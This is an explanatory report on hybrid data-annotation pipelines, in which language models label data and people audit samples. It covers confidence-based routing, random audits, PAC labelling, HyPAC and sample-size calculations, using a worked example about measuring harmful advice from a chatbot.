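# Hybrid annotation pipelines: model labelling checked by human audits

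## What is a hybrid annotation pipeline, and what are the human audits for?

In a hybrid annotation pipeline, a machine-learning model labels a collection of data and people label or check part of it. The model is now usually a large language model (LLM), the kind of system behind chatbots. An LLM can apply written instructions to a text or an image without special training for the task. Companies use these pipelines to prepare training data and to monitor what appears on their platforms, and researchers use them to count things in bodies of text too large for anyone to read. Their appeal is lower cost. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) puts TikTok's spending on human annotation in the tens of millions of dollars a month. People are still involved because model accuracy varies from task to task. Part of their work is to audit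 the model by labelling a sample of the items it has already labelled, to measure or correct its errors.

Annotation means adding information to data, such as a tag that marks a message as spam. Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023), in *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, distinguish the annotation scheme, which defines the available labels, from the guideline, which explains when to apply each one. TikTok's guidelines often have dozens of items and tens of thousands of words. The model label is the label the model gives an item, and the reference label is the one the item would get under the agreed human procedure. A model label is an error if it differs from the reference label. The agreed procedure may use a single trained annotator or several. For sexually suggestive videos, TikTok has used two independent annotators and a third to break ties. The reference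 label therefore depends on an agreement about whose judgement counts, and the people who supply it also make mistakes.

Checking labellers on a sample predates labelling by language models. In crowdsourcing, where strangers on platforms such as Amazon's Mechanical Turk label items for small payments, project managers mix test questions with known answers into the real ones and use the results to retrain or drop unreliable workers. Klie and colleagues cite advice from 2010 to do this. Meanwhile, projects on historical and handwritten documents used software to produce a first version, which people then corrected. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) lists several examples, including a 2019 dataset whose makers sent only the low-confidence items for further checking. Language models then took over the first pass. Yi cites a 2021 paper by Wang and colleagues, which reported cutting costs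 by 50–96% by asking people to relabel only the items on which the model was least confident. *Hands-On Tutorial* (Artemova, Tsvigun and colleagues, 2024) similarly defines hybrid labelling as giving the simple items to the model and the complex ones to people.

### One item from guideline to release

For example, a team might want to know how often a chatbot gives harmful advice. In one conversation the team has collected, a user says she feels well and asks whether she can stop taking her blood-pressure tablets, and the chatbot replies that she can.

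The work starts with the guideline, which has to specify whether advice to drop a prescribed drug counts as harmful, and whether it still counts if the chatbot also mentions a doctor. A few people then label a small set as a pilot and revise the guideline where they disagree. Klie and colleagues recommend including as many difficult cases as possible in the pilot, since late changes to a guideline can force a team to label everything again. In a hybrid pipeline, the pilot also tests the model. *Prompt Quality and Pull Request Outcomes* (2026), a study of programming with LLMs, compared model labels with human ones on each dimension to be scored, used the model to label the dimensions where agreement was good enough, and left the others to people.

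The model then labels every conversation in the collection "harmful" or "not harmful", often with a confidence score, a number meant to show how likely the label is to be right. Routing means deciding, for each item, whether to keep the model's label or have a person label the item instead. TikTok's rule uses two thresholds. The model's label stands if the predicted probability of a violation is very high or very low, and people label the videos in between. If the model labels the blood-pressure conversation "not harmful" with high confidence, the label stands and nobody reads the conversation.

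At the audit stage, the team draws a random sample from the labels that were kept. Each item has a known chance of being audited, say 1 in 100. If the blood-pressure conversation is in the sample, an auditor labels it, either without seeing the model's label (a blind audit) or by accepting or changing that label (assisted review). She decides that the advice was harmful. If anyone doubts her decision, an expert or a panel settles the matter, which is called adjudication. The team corrects the label and looks for the reason behind the mistake. Klie and colleagues advise working in batches so that a team can fix the guideline between batches. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) says that before release, project managers should remove or replace the faulty labels they have found. Klie and colleagues also recommend inspecting a sample of the finished dataset and publishing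 its error rate.

### A running example

The calculations from here on use an invented example. A model labels 100,000 chatbot conversations for harmful advice. It flags 8,000, of which 4,800 contain harmful advice. Of the 92,000 it does not flag, 920 also contain harmful advice.

| | Harmful by the reference label | Not harmful by the reference label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 4,800 | 3,200 | 8,000 |
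| Not flagged | 920 | 91,080 | 92,000 |
| Total | 5,720 | 94,280 | 100,000 |

Prevalence, the share of all items that truly belong to the category, is 5,720 out of 100,000, or 5.72%. A team that only counted the flags would report 8%, about two fifths higher than the true figure. The error rate is the share of labels that differ from the reference label. The 3,200 false flags and 920 misses make 4,120 errors, or 4.12%. Precision, the share of flagged items that truly belong to the category, is 4,800 out of 8,000, or 60%. Recall, the share of true cases that the model flags, is 4,800 out of 5,720, or 84%.

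An error rate of 4.12% means that the model is right about 96% of the time, which sounds reassuring until one looks at the flags, two in five of which are wrong. The accuracy figure comes mostly from the 91,080 harmless conversations that the model leaves alone. A program that never flagged anything would score 94.28% on the same data and find no harmful advice at all. For this reason Klie and colleagues discourage the use of plain percentage agreement, particularly where one label is much more common than the other. One alternative is Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

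κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

In the example, the observed agreement is 0.959 and the chance agreement is 0.872, so kappa is about 0.68. This is less flattering than 96%, but precision and recall are still needed to tell whether the errors are false flags or misses.

### Why checking the doubtful items is not enough

A real team wouldn't have the table above, because it wouldn't have reference labels for all 100,000 conversations. Suppose the team sends people the 10,000 conversations on which the model was least confident, and they find and correct 2,500 wrong labels. If they make no mistakes of their own, the dataset's error rate falls from 4.12% to 1.62%. But the team doesn't know either percentage, because it has no information about the other 90,000 labels.

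*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for what can be concluded from the checked labels alone. The unchecked labels might all be right or all wrong, so in this case the model's original error rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 92.5%. The team also can't assume that the error rate among the doubtful items applies to the rest. A quarter of the doubtful labels were wrong, and applying that rate to the other 90,000 would give 22,500 errors, when the true number is 1,620.

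A random audit can estimate how many errors remain in the 90,000 conversations that nobody checked. If the team draws 1,000 of them at random, it should find about 18 errors. Each sampled conversation stands for 90, so the team can estimate that about 1,620 errors remain. This estimate does not require trustworthy confidence scores. Choi and colleagues explain that it is valid because the items people check in each group are chosen at random and the calculation gives each group its proper weight. Unlike routing, the audit does almost nothing to improve the dataset itself, since the team can correct only the 18 errors it finds and has to leave the other 1,600 or so.

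This matters because models are wrong often enough when they are confident. In tests by Choi and colleagues on a benchmark of questions that combine text and images, all eight models were overconfident on average. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports that hate-speech classifiers trained on LLM labels made between 11% and 39% of their errors with a confidence above 0.90. A confident mistake is called an "unknown unknown", and any method that searches only among uncertain items will miss it. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) gives the example of a classifier that, after training on unrepresentative pictures, labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

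A model's confidence is a particularly poor guide to whether a label is correct when the labelling guideline is at fault. RVL-CDIP, a collection of 400,000 labelled documents that predates LLM annotation, contains many wrong labels because nobody had defined the boundaries between some of its categories. The errors are all in the same direction, so a model trained on these labels learns the mistaken convention and assigns high confidence to wrong answers. This is why *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) relies on human review to establish the error rate.

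### Three uses of an audit

The most obvious use of human audits is to estimate the error rate. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* (2024) finds that manually inspecting a random sample is the best way to get a precise estimate, even after considering software that detects label errors as an alternative. A team can use the estimate to decide whether to accept a batch or send it back.

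The estimate depends on how the team drew the sample. If the team in the running example audited equal numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations to see enough of each, it would find errors in 40% of the flagged ones and 1% of the unflagged ones. That is 20.5% overall, about five times the true rate. Weighting each group by its real size corrects this: 8% of 40% plus 92% of 1% gives 4.12%. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers blindly labelled 300 chatbot conversations by whether the user's task had been completed, with equal numbers drawn from each of the model's three labels. One agreed with the model on 52% of the conversations and the other on 39%. After reweighting to the full collection, the estimates rose to 72% and 81% respectively, so the second researcher now had the higher agreement. Without reweighting, a figure describes only the sample. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026),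 on psychological risk in chatbot responses, reports 92.4% agreement between LLM and human labels on a deliberately targeted sample and warns against reading this as accuracy in the population.

An audit can also correct a result without correcting the individual labels. Once the auditors know that 60% of flags are right and that 1% of unflagged conversations are misses, they can replace the model's prevalence figure of 8% with a better one, 5.72% (60% of 8% plus 1% of 92%). Nearly all of the 4,120 wrong labels are still in the dataset, but they no longer bias the published figure. This may be enough for a researcher who wants a percentage, but it doesn't help someone who intends to act on each flag.

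The remaining use of audits is to find and fix faults. Auditors care less about how many errors there are than about what the errors have in common, as with the missing category boundaries in RVL-CDIP. The fix may be a clearer guideline, a different prompt or more training. In the pipeline described in *A Scalable Pipeline for LLM-Teacher Distillation Labeling* (2026), people spot-check a small fraction of the labels chosen by a judge model, and the team retrains the judge on data that includes every disagreement. The sample need not be random. A team that suspects problems with medical questions can check those questions, as long as it doesn't report the result as the overall error rate.

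### Four ways to combine them

Some teams have people review every item with the model's label in view. This makes each check faster but doesn't reduce the number of checks, so the running example would still need 100,000. Babaeipour, Charest and Wright (2026), in *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency*, tried assisted review with 13 clinical research coordinators, who extracted details from drug trial protocols. Each did one task from scratch and one in a spreadsheet that a model had already filled in. By the coordinators' own timekeeping, the pre-filled one took at least 40% less time. The weakness of assisted review is that nobody gives an independent opinion. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), three reviewers each examined 60 labels produced by GPT-6 Astra Pro and confirmed every one. The paper classes this as confirmation,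 not independent agreement.

Routing alone is cheaper. Chen and colleagues calculate that TikTok's thresholds cut human labour by 27% to 85%, depending on the type of content, with quality no worse than that of manual work. They mention that quality staff randomly re-checked labels in the older manual process, but don't say whether these checks also cover labels accepted from the model. Spotify's *How We Generated Millions of Content Annotations* describes a variant that routes items by disagreement instead of model confidence. An LLM system runs in parallel with human experts, and the company computes an agreement score for items on which opinions may differ. Items without a clear resolution go to its most senior annotators. This method misses mistakes that the LLM and the experts all make, and Spotify describes no random audit that might catch them.

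With a random audit alone, the model labels everything and people check a random sample. In the running example, an audit of 1,000 conversations would find about 41 errors, enough for a fair estimate of the error rate, but would leave about 4,080 uncorrected. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026), a published study similar to the example, used LLMs to label the replies of the companion chatbot Replika by type and as harmful or not. The researchers annotated 100 pairs of messages by hand, and the model's labels for reply type matched theirs 84% of the time.

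Combining routing with a random audit takes more human work than using either alone, but each catches errors the other misses. Yi has two models transcribe French medical directories from 1887 to 1906, keeps the text where they agree, and has a person decide where they differ. If the two err independently, at rates of 8.7% and 4.4%, both will be wrong less than 0.4% of the time. Independence is a strong assumption, though, and at TikTok, Chen and colleagues noticed that a second or third model often returned the same label as the first. Yi therefore also sends a random subset of the agreed items to a person. Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026) give the most general version in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, where "audit" refers to both kinds of check. A person reviews every item below a confidence threshold and each item above it with a small fixed probability.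 If that probability is 5%, an error found among the confident items counts as 20. They prove that adjusting the threshold using these weighted errors keeps the share of unreviewed errors close to a chosen target in the long run, whatever the data look like, provided that errors keep occurring and the reviewer is always right.

Babaeipour and colleagues used the combined design to build the reference labels for their clinical-trial study. For each piece of information in 23 trial protocols, they had three candidate answers, one from a human annotator and two from LLMs. A third LLM, GPT-5, read the protocol and the candidates in random order, without being told where each came from, and gave a final answer with a confidence score from 0 to 100. Human experts then reviewed the 40 answers with the lowest scores and upheld 35. They also reviewed 24 of the other answers, chosen at random, and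 upheld them all. The researchers conclude that their labels are about as accurate as fully manual, double-blind annotation. But 24 is a small sample. If 12% of the remaining answers were wrong, a random sample of that size would still contain no errors about one time in twenty.

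## Which items should a person label instead of the model?

Ideally, people would label exactly the items that the model gets wrong. Identifying those items would require already knowing the right answers, so a team instead needs a signal that it can compute for every item without them, and a threshold above which a person labels the item. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* that, for their method, the best possible signal given enough data is the true probability that the model's label is wrong. The signals in use are all attempts to approximate that probability.

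### Signals of doubt

An LLM writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each one, so using these probabilities to measure uncertainty takes no extra computation. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) averages the probabilities over an answer and subtracts the average from 1, so an answer whose tokens average 0.9 has an uncertainty of 0.1. Some commercial services don't give customers the probabilities. The score also combines uncertainty about the label with uncertainty about the wording, so a right answer that could be phrased in several ways can score as more uncertain than a wrong one.

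A team that can't see token probabilities can ask the model how confident it is. This works with any chatbot, though the replies can be unreliable. Zeng and colleagues averaged ten such replies per answer and compared the result with token probabilities. In one test, doubtful answers from a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, went to an expert, and the error rate had to stay below 5%. On maths problems, using stated confidence saved 66% of the labelling cost, while using token probabilities saved 71%. On logic puzzles, the savings were 1% and 44%. The researchers could not extract a stated confidence for one model's answers to programming tasks, so they had to ask a different model.

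Another option is to put the same question to the model several times and see whether the answers vary. Huang and colleagues describe CoAnnotating, a method from 2023, as dividing work between LLMs and people in this way. It uses entropy, a measure of spread:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the share of runs that gave each answer. If ten runs all label the blood-pressure conversation "not harmful", the entropy is 0. If they split nine to one it is 0.47, and if they split evenly it is 1. In maths tasks, Huang and colleagues could keep more of the correct labels with a signal based on repeated runs than with token probabilities. This method requires several runs per item, and it fails when the model makes the same mistake every time. A model that misinterprets the guideline will probably do so in all ten runs. Comparing different models helps only if their mistakes differ, and at TikTok the models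 often made the same mistakes.

### Models that check other models

A second model, called a verifier, can also check whether each proposed label is right for its item. In *ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o labelled images, short texts and questions about medical scans. A verifier then estimated the probability that each label was wrong, and people reviewed the most suspect labels. The best results usually came from a verifier other than GPT-4o, although GPT-4o checking its own labels was close behind on most of the six datasets. Having the verifier reason step by step before giving its estimate also helped.

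With open models, Lin and colleagues could also ask whether there was an error and estimate the probability of one as P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)), using the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no". Signals based on a model's internal probabilities beat the best prompted verifier on only two of the six datasets, mainly because these probabilities weren't available for the strongest models. The researchers recommend testing the available models on a small set of human labels, then using the most accurate one to label and the second most accurate to verify.

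They also trained classifiers on the resulting data. On five of the six datasets, these scored within two percentage points of classifiers trained entirely on human labels, with people reviewing between 10% and 34% of the items. But the researchers had set the share of items people reviewed equal to GPT-4o's error rate on each dataset, 11.52% in one case, and they knew that rate because they already had all the human labels. A team without those labels would first have to pay people to label a sample to estimate the rate.

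Some verifiers change labels themselves instead of passing them to a person. Ahtisham, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI Annotation Orchestration*, tested this on 1,881 messages by tutors in 30 online maths sessions. GPT-5, Claude 3 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash each sorted the messages into eleven types, such as giving a hint or giving praise. Then either the same model or one of the other two checked each label against the written definitions and kept or revised it. Without verification, the average kappa with the reference labels was 0.32. It rose to 0.64 when models checked their own labels and to 0.44 when they checked each other's. Some pairings of models did worse than no verification.

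This seems to contradict Lin and colleagues' finding that a different model usually made the better verifier, but the tasks differ. Their verifier only ranked labels by how likely they seemed to be wrong, and a person made the corrections. A verifier that revises labels itself can also replace a right label with a wrong one.

The tutoring figures also call for caution, because Gemini helped to set the standard against which it was tested. One researcher and Gemini each labelled every message, and where they agreed, that label became the reference label. An outside reviewer settled the other 501 without knowing which labels were Gemini's. After checking its own labels, Gemini had the highest average kappa, 0.77. Ahtisham and colleagues see no evidence of bias, since Gemini did not stand out before verification. Their averages are also inconsistent. They put all three models above 0.60 after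 self-checking, but with Gemini at 0.77 and GPT at 0.73, their overall average of 0.64 would leave Claude at about 0.42. They also contradict themselves on whether Claude raises or lowers agreement when it checks GPT's labels. The general gain from self-checking is plausible, but this evidence is too weak to justify choosing a particular pair of models. The experiment also didn't test whether a verifier's objections would lead human reviewers to the right items.

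### PAC labelling: setting the threshold from a sample

Whatever the signal, someone has to decide how uncertain the model must be before a person labels the item. People often pick a round number, such as 10% uncertainty. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, propose choosing the threshold from data instead. In their method, PAC labelling, the user sets a maximum error rate ε for the finished dataset and an acceptable chance α of exceeding it.

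In the running example, the model's error rate is 4.12%. Suppose the team wants at most 2% of the final labels to be wrong and accepts a 5% chance of missing this target. It has an uncertainty score for each of the 100,000 conversations and begins by drawing some at random and having experts label them. (The method also allows unequal chances of selection, if the calculation corrects for them.)

The team then considers every possible threshold u. If it kept the model's label for each conversation at or below u and had experts label the rest, the only errors left would be those in the kept labels:

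L(u) = wrong model labels with uncertainty up to u / all items

The team can't calculate L(u) directly, but it can estimate it from the sample and add a margin for bad luck. This gives an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true value exceeds only with a small, chosen probability. For a large sample of m items drawn with equal chances, with p the share of the whole sample that has a wrong model label and an uncertainty up to u, a simple version is:

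upper bound = p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p) / m)

The number 1.645 corresponds to a 5% chance of error. One threshold separates the 10,000 most doubtful conversations from the other 90,000, which contain 1,620 wrong labels. A sample of 1,000 would include about 16 of these wrong labels, so the estimate is 1.6% and the upper bound is 2.25%, which is over the limit. A sample of 4,000 would include about 65, so the estimate is 1.63% and the upper bound is 1.95%, which is acceptable.

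Next, the team starts at the lowest uncertainty and raises the threshold until the upper bound first exceeds 2%. Experts label every conversation at or above that threshold, and the team keeps the model's labels for the rest. The team can also correct any errors it found in the sample. With the sample of 4,000, experts would label roughly 13,500 conversations in all. A smaller sample requires fewer labels at the start but may require more later. With the sample of 1,000, the threshold would have to be lower, and more than 10,000 doubtful conversations would go to experts.

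Candès and colleagues prove that the share of wrong labels in the finished dataset is at most ε with probability at least 1 − α. They treat the dataset as fixed, so the only randomness is in which items the team samples. The proof makes no assumption about the accuracy of the model or the quality of the uncertainty scores, but if the scores are useless, experts end up labelling nearly everything. The guarantee requires a valid upper bound. The simple formula above is only approximately valid, and for their main tests on text and images the researchers used a more complicated one that holds for samples of any size.

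PAC labelling checks thousands of thresholds against one sample without needing a multiple-testing correction. Such a correction is normally used because each bound has a 5% chance of being too low, and among a hundred independent checks at least one almost certainly would be. It would make every bound stricter and send more work to experts. PAC labelling doesn't need it because the error is monotone, meaning that raising the threshold keeps more model labels, which can add errors but can't remove any. There is therefore a single threshold at which the true error first passes the target. The procedure moves upwards and stops at the first bound over the limit, so it can go too far only if the bound at that threshold is too low. The chance of this is at most 5%, however many other thresholds are checked. If a bound at a lower threshold is too high, the procedure stops early, which wastes expert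 labels but does no other harm.

### What PAC labelling saved

Candès and colleagues tested the method on data that experts had already labelled, revealing an expert's label only when the method required one. GPT-4o labelled the political bias of news articles, the stance of headlines on global warming, and whether texts contained misinformation, and its stated confidence was used to measure uncertainty. For ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, the labels and probabilities came from ResNet-152, an older image classifier. The table gives results for a 5% error target over 1,000 repetitions, alongside a fixed rule that sends an item to an expert when the uncertainty is 10% or more. For PAC labelling, the table shows the error level that 95% of repetitions did not exceed.

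| Task | Error with model labels only | Expert labels saved by PAC labelling | Error with PAC labelling | Expert labels saved by fixed 10% rule | Error with fixed 10% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media bias | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% | 17.8% | 3.0% |
| Climate stance | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% | 62.5% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% | 50.4% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 59.6% | 4.7% | 60.3% | 3.2% |

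The fixed rule broke the 5% limit on two of the text tasks. On climate stance, it kept the 62.5% of labels to which GPT-4o had given an uncertainty below 10%. All the remaining errors were among these, so about 16% of the kept labels were wrong. GPT-4o's confidence was therefore badly calibrated, since labels with a stated uncertainty of 10% should be wrong 10% of the time. A fixed threshold relies on calibration, but PAC labelling mainly needs the scores to put the items in a sensible order, because it sets its cutoff using the sample.

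The fixed rule did better than PAC labelling on media bias, saving more labels with fewer errors. But a team using it could not have told this task from the climate one. A stricter fixed rule, set at 5% uncertainty, was safe on all four tasks but saved under 3% of expert labels on misinformation.

The number of human labels saved depends heavily on the confidence signal used to choose which items people label. ResNet-152 on ImageNet and GPT-4o on misinformation had similar error rates, yet PAC labelling saved 60% of the human labels on ImageNet and 18% on misinformation. The tasks differ in other ways, but a likely reason is that ResNet-152's probabilities separated its right answers from its wrong ones much better than GPT-4o's stated confidence did.

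A second model can increase the saving. On media bias, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8% of the expert labels, and using GPT-4o alone saved 14%. Candès and colleagues then trained a router, a small model that decides which of the two should label each article, and the saving rose to 42%. They trained the router to reduce the number of items above the uncertainty threshold, rather than simply to choose the more accurate model. A model that is always right but always unsure would save nothing, since all its items would go to experts. The researchers trained a new uncertainty score along with the router, so the choice of model may not explain the whole gain. The training requires a set of articles with expert labels.

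### HyPAC: a slower model before the expert

Zeng and colleagues extend this approach to three sources of labels with HyPAC, a method that uses two uncertainty thresholds. Items below both thresholds keep the label of a fast, cheap model, items between them go to a slower model that reasons at length, and items above both go to a person. To set the thresholds, the team labels a calibration set, computes an upper bound on the error for each pair, and chooses the cheapest pair whose bound is within the target.

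The main result is for MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. With a 5% error target, HyPAC reduced the annotation cost by 78.51%, with an average error of 4%. Pairing an expert with only the fast model saved 71%, and pairing an expert with only the slow model saved 67%.

These percentages depend on how the researchers measure cost. They use tokens, and count an expert's answer as 32,768 tokens, the most that a model may generate. In a variant based on actual model prices, an expert's answer costs about 0.2 yuan, or three US cents. A real mathematician would cost far more, which would probably increase the percentage saved, because the models would then account for very little of the total cost. However, no experts took part. The test used the benchmark's stored answers as the expert labels and treated them as always right.

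The calibration labels matter more, because the researchers' formula for savings leaves them out. The researchers used 300 of the 500 problems in MATH-500 for calibration and looked up the answer to each with a probability of 0.9, so they needed about 270 expert labels. The formula covers only the other 200 problems, which cost about as much to label as 43 expert answers. Adding the calibration labels brings the total to the equivalent of about 313 expert answers for 500 problems, and the saving falls from the published 78.5% to about 37%. In a collection of 100,000 items, 270 labels would hardly affect the total, so the published figure may be realistic for a large project.

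The target was also easy to meet. The slower model answers 96% of MATH-500 correctly, so a team that used it for every problem would have had a 4% error rate without experts. The team would still have needed some expert labels to measure that rate.

Zeng and colleagues describe their guarantee as independent of the data and the models. But their proof that error is monotone assumes that the slow model is at least as accurate as the fast one at every level of uncertainty, and being more accurate overall doesn't ensure this. Using two thresholds also means that many pairs, rather than a single point, lie on the boundary of what is acceptable, and an unrepresentative sample at any of them could let a bad pair through. The proof covers all of them with one 5% allowance, and it isn't clear that the argument for a single threshold justifies this. The main experiments also use the approximate upper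 bound, and the researchers found that with this bound, more than 5% of runs exceeded the target error in some cases.

They also compare HyPAC with CoAnnotating and report that CoAnnotating exceeded a 5% error target on three benchmarks. They tested their own adaptation of CoAnnotating, which picks the cheapest thresholds whose average error on the calibration set is at most 5%, with no margin for sampling error. This rule will often exceed the target because it favours thresholds whose error was low in the sample by chance. The comparison is good evidence for using an upper confidence bound, but it doesn't measure how the original CoAnnotating performs.

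### The whole dataset or only the model's part

PAC labelling limits the error rate of the whole dataset, including the expert labels, which count as correct. On media bias, experts labelled 86% of the articles. The errors, up to 4.1% of the dataset, were all in the 14% that GPT-4o labelled. Dividing 4.1% by 14% suggests that nearly 30% of the model's labels were wrong. This estimate is rough because the 4.1% comes from an unlucky run and the 14% is an average, but even if that run also kept more model labels than usual, about a fifth of them would be wrong. This may not matter to someone who needs a good dataset overall, but it matters a great deal to someone who will act on individual labels or keep only the model's labels.

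Huang and colleagues instead limit the error rate among the labels that the team accepts from the model. They start with a calibration set that people have labelled and find the items that the model got wrong. For each new item, they calculate the share of these known mistakes that had a lower uncertainty than the new item. This share is the item's p-value, and a small one means that the model is more certain than it was on almost any of its known mistakes. Suppose the model labelled 100,000 items and got about 4% of them wrong, which is about 4,000 labels. If the team accepts every label with a p-value up to 0.02, the accepted group should include around 2% of those wrong labels, or 80. For at most 1% of accepted labels to be wrong, the group must contain at least 8,000 labels. The method accepts the largest group that passes this test.

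With the error limit set at 10%, it accepted 73% of the labels that one image classifier gave to ImageNet, and 9.98% of these were wrong. On medical exam questions, where the language model Llama-3.1-8B was wrong 40% of the time, the method accepted only 21% of the labels, and 9.94% of these were wrong. As with PAC labelling, the tests used existing labels instead of collecting new ones.

The guarantee is stricter about where the errors are, but it limits only the average error over many repetitions. Any single run may exceed the limit, whereas PAC labelling limits the chance of that happening. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration items and the new items come independently from the same source.

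### What the guarantees leave out

All three methods define an error as a difference from the human label, so none of them protects against experts who are wrong. They also don't cover drift, a change over time in the data, the model or the guidelines. HyPAC did stay within its error target when Zeng and colleagues brightened the test photographs, but its savings fell by half as more items went to the costlier sources. Brightening is a mild test, though, because it seems to make the classifier less confident as well as less accurate, and new material that the model confidently gets wrong would be more dangerous.

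Errors can also be concentrated in one part of a dataset when the overall error rate is low. In the running example, a team with a 5% target could accept all 100,000 model labels and satisfy both kinds of guarantee, even though two in five flags are false. Errors may cluster by subject too. Suppose 2,000 of the 90,000 conversations below the threshold are about prescribed drugs and contain half of the 1,620 wrong labels. The model is then wrong on about 40% of the drug conversations, but the dataset as a whole still meets the 2% target.

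Candès and colleagues partly solve this by recalibrating the uncertainty scores by subgroup. Experts label a small sample, and the team sorts it by subgroup and uncertainty level. If the model's labels for drug conversations with an uncertainty score of around 5% are wrong 40% of the time, the team adds 35 percentage points to the score of every drug conversation at that level. It repeats this for each combination of subgroup and uncertainty level until the scores roughly match the observed error rates. More drug conversations then cross the threshold and go to experts, and experts spend less time on subjects where the model's scores were needlessly high.

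On media bias, the researchers had GPT-4o sort the articles into five groups by how liberal or conservative their sources were. Recalibration raised the saving from 13.7% to 16.7%, and the overall error stayed below 5%. They don't report error rates for the five groups, and the guarantee still applies only to the dataset as a whole. The method also works only for subgroups that someone has thought of or that software can find.

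Huang and colleagues describe an extension of their method that controls the error rate separately in each group. The extension requires enough calibration labels from every group. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain only about 20 on prescribed drugs, so the team would have to sample those more heavily.

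## How many model labels should be audited, and how should they be chosen?

The simplest audit uses a simple random sample, in which every model label has the same chance of selection. The error rate it gives is only an estimate, and another sample would give a slightly different figure. The standard error measures how far such estimates typically fall from the true rate:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

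Here p is the true error rate and n is the number of items audited. About 95% of reasonably large samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of p, a distance called the margin of error. In the running example p is 4.12%, so auditing 1,000 items gives a standard error of 0.63 percentage points and a margin of error of 1.2 points. The team's estimate will usually fall between 2.9% and 5.4%.

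Turning the formula round gives the number of audits needed for a chosen margin m:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / m²

The team has to guess p in advance. If it guesses 5%, a margin of one percentage point takes about 1,825 audits and a margin of half a percentage point takes about 7,300, because halving the margin quadruples the number of audits. If the true rate is higher than the guess, the margin will be wider than planned.

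The formula fails when errors are few. An audit that finds no errors would have a standard error of zero, as if the team were certain that every label was right. *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation* advises against this approximation for low error rates and recommends exact intervals instead, using a method from 1934. The exact upper bound, u, is the error rate at which an audit would have only a 5% chance of finding as few errors as it did. If it found none, this means:

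(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05

If an audit of 300 randomly chosen labels finds no errors, the 95% upper confidence limit on the error rate, u, is 0.99%. A collection of 100,000 labels could therefore still contain about 1,000 wrong ones. When an audit finds no errors, u is approximately 3 divided by the number of labels audited.

Many published audits are smaller than this. In their survey of datasets, Klie and colleagues found that only 18% of publications with human annotation reported an error rate. Among those that did, the median sample was 200 items and the median error rate was 6%. With a sample of that size, a measured rate of 6% could easily reflect a true rate anywhere from 3% to 10%.

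### The number audited matters more than the share

The size of the collection affects the standard error only through a correction for sampling without replacement. This correction multiplies the standard error by √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of items audited and N is the size of the collection. For 1,000 audits, the correction is 0.995 if the collection has 100,000 items and 0.9995 if it has a million, and the standard error is 0.63 points in both cases. The correction matters only when the audit covers much of the collection. For example, auditing 1,000 items out of 2,000 would reduce the standard error by about 30%.

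Some advice nevertheless sets the audit as a percentage. In *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026) say that experts typically need to label 5–10% of a corpus, but they give no calculation for this range. They want to correct regressions that use LLM labels, not estimate an error rate, but there too the uncertainty from the experts' sample depends mainly on how many items it contains. The table applies their percentages to collections with the error rate of the running example.

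| Size of collection | Audits at 5% | Margin of error (points) | Audits at 10% | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 50 | 5.4 | 100 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 1.7 | 1,000 | 1.2 |
| 100,000 | 5,000 | 0.5 | 10,000 | 0.4 |
| 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 0.2 | 100,000 | 0.1 |

The rule gives sensible audit sizes for collections of 10,000 or 20,000 items. A researcher with 1,000 documents would audit 50 and expect to find two errors, which is too few to estimate the error rate well. A company with a million documents would pay for at least 50,000 human labels and probably get more precision than it needs.

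### What 1,000 audits reveal in the running example

A simple random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 80 that the model flagged and 920 that it didn't. About 57 would contain harmful advice, of which the model would have flagged 48 and missed 9. The team would estimate recall from those 57 conversations, with a margin of error of nearly 10 points, so it might well get 75% or 93% when the true figure is 84%. It would estimate precision from the 80 flagged conversations, with a margin of 11 points. The estimated prevalence of harmful advice, calculated from the auditors' labels alone, would have a standard error of 0.73 points.

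The sample spends 92% of the auditors' time on unflagged conversations, nearly all of which are harmless. The team can instead divide the collection into groups, called strata, and decide how many items to draw at random from each. This is stratified sampling. If W is a group's share of the collection, p the share of its audited items that contain harmful advice and n the number audited, then:

prevalence = Σ W p

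standard error = √(Σ W² p(1 − p) / n)

If the team audits 500 flagged and 500 unflagged conversations, the flagged group contributes 0.08² × 0.6 × 0.4 / 500, or 0.0000031, to the variance. The unflagged group contributes 0.92² × 0.01 × 0.99 / 500, or 0.0000168. The standard error is the square root of their sum, which is 0.0045, or 0.45 percentage points.

Since most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged group, moving some audits there improves the estimate. The best split is called Neyman allocation, which *TS-Neyman* (2026) traces to a paper of 1934. It sets each group's number of audits in proportion to the group's size times its standard deviation, a measure of how much the items in it differ:

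n for a group ∝ N × S, with S = √(p(1 − p)) for yes-or-no labels

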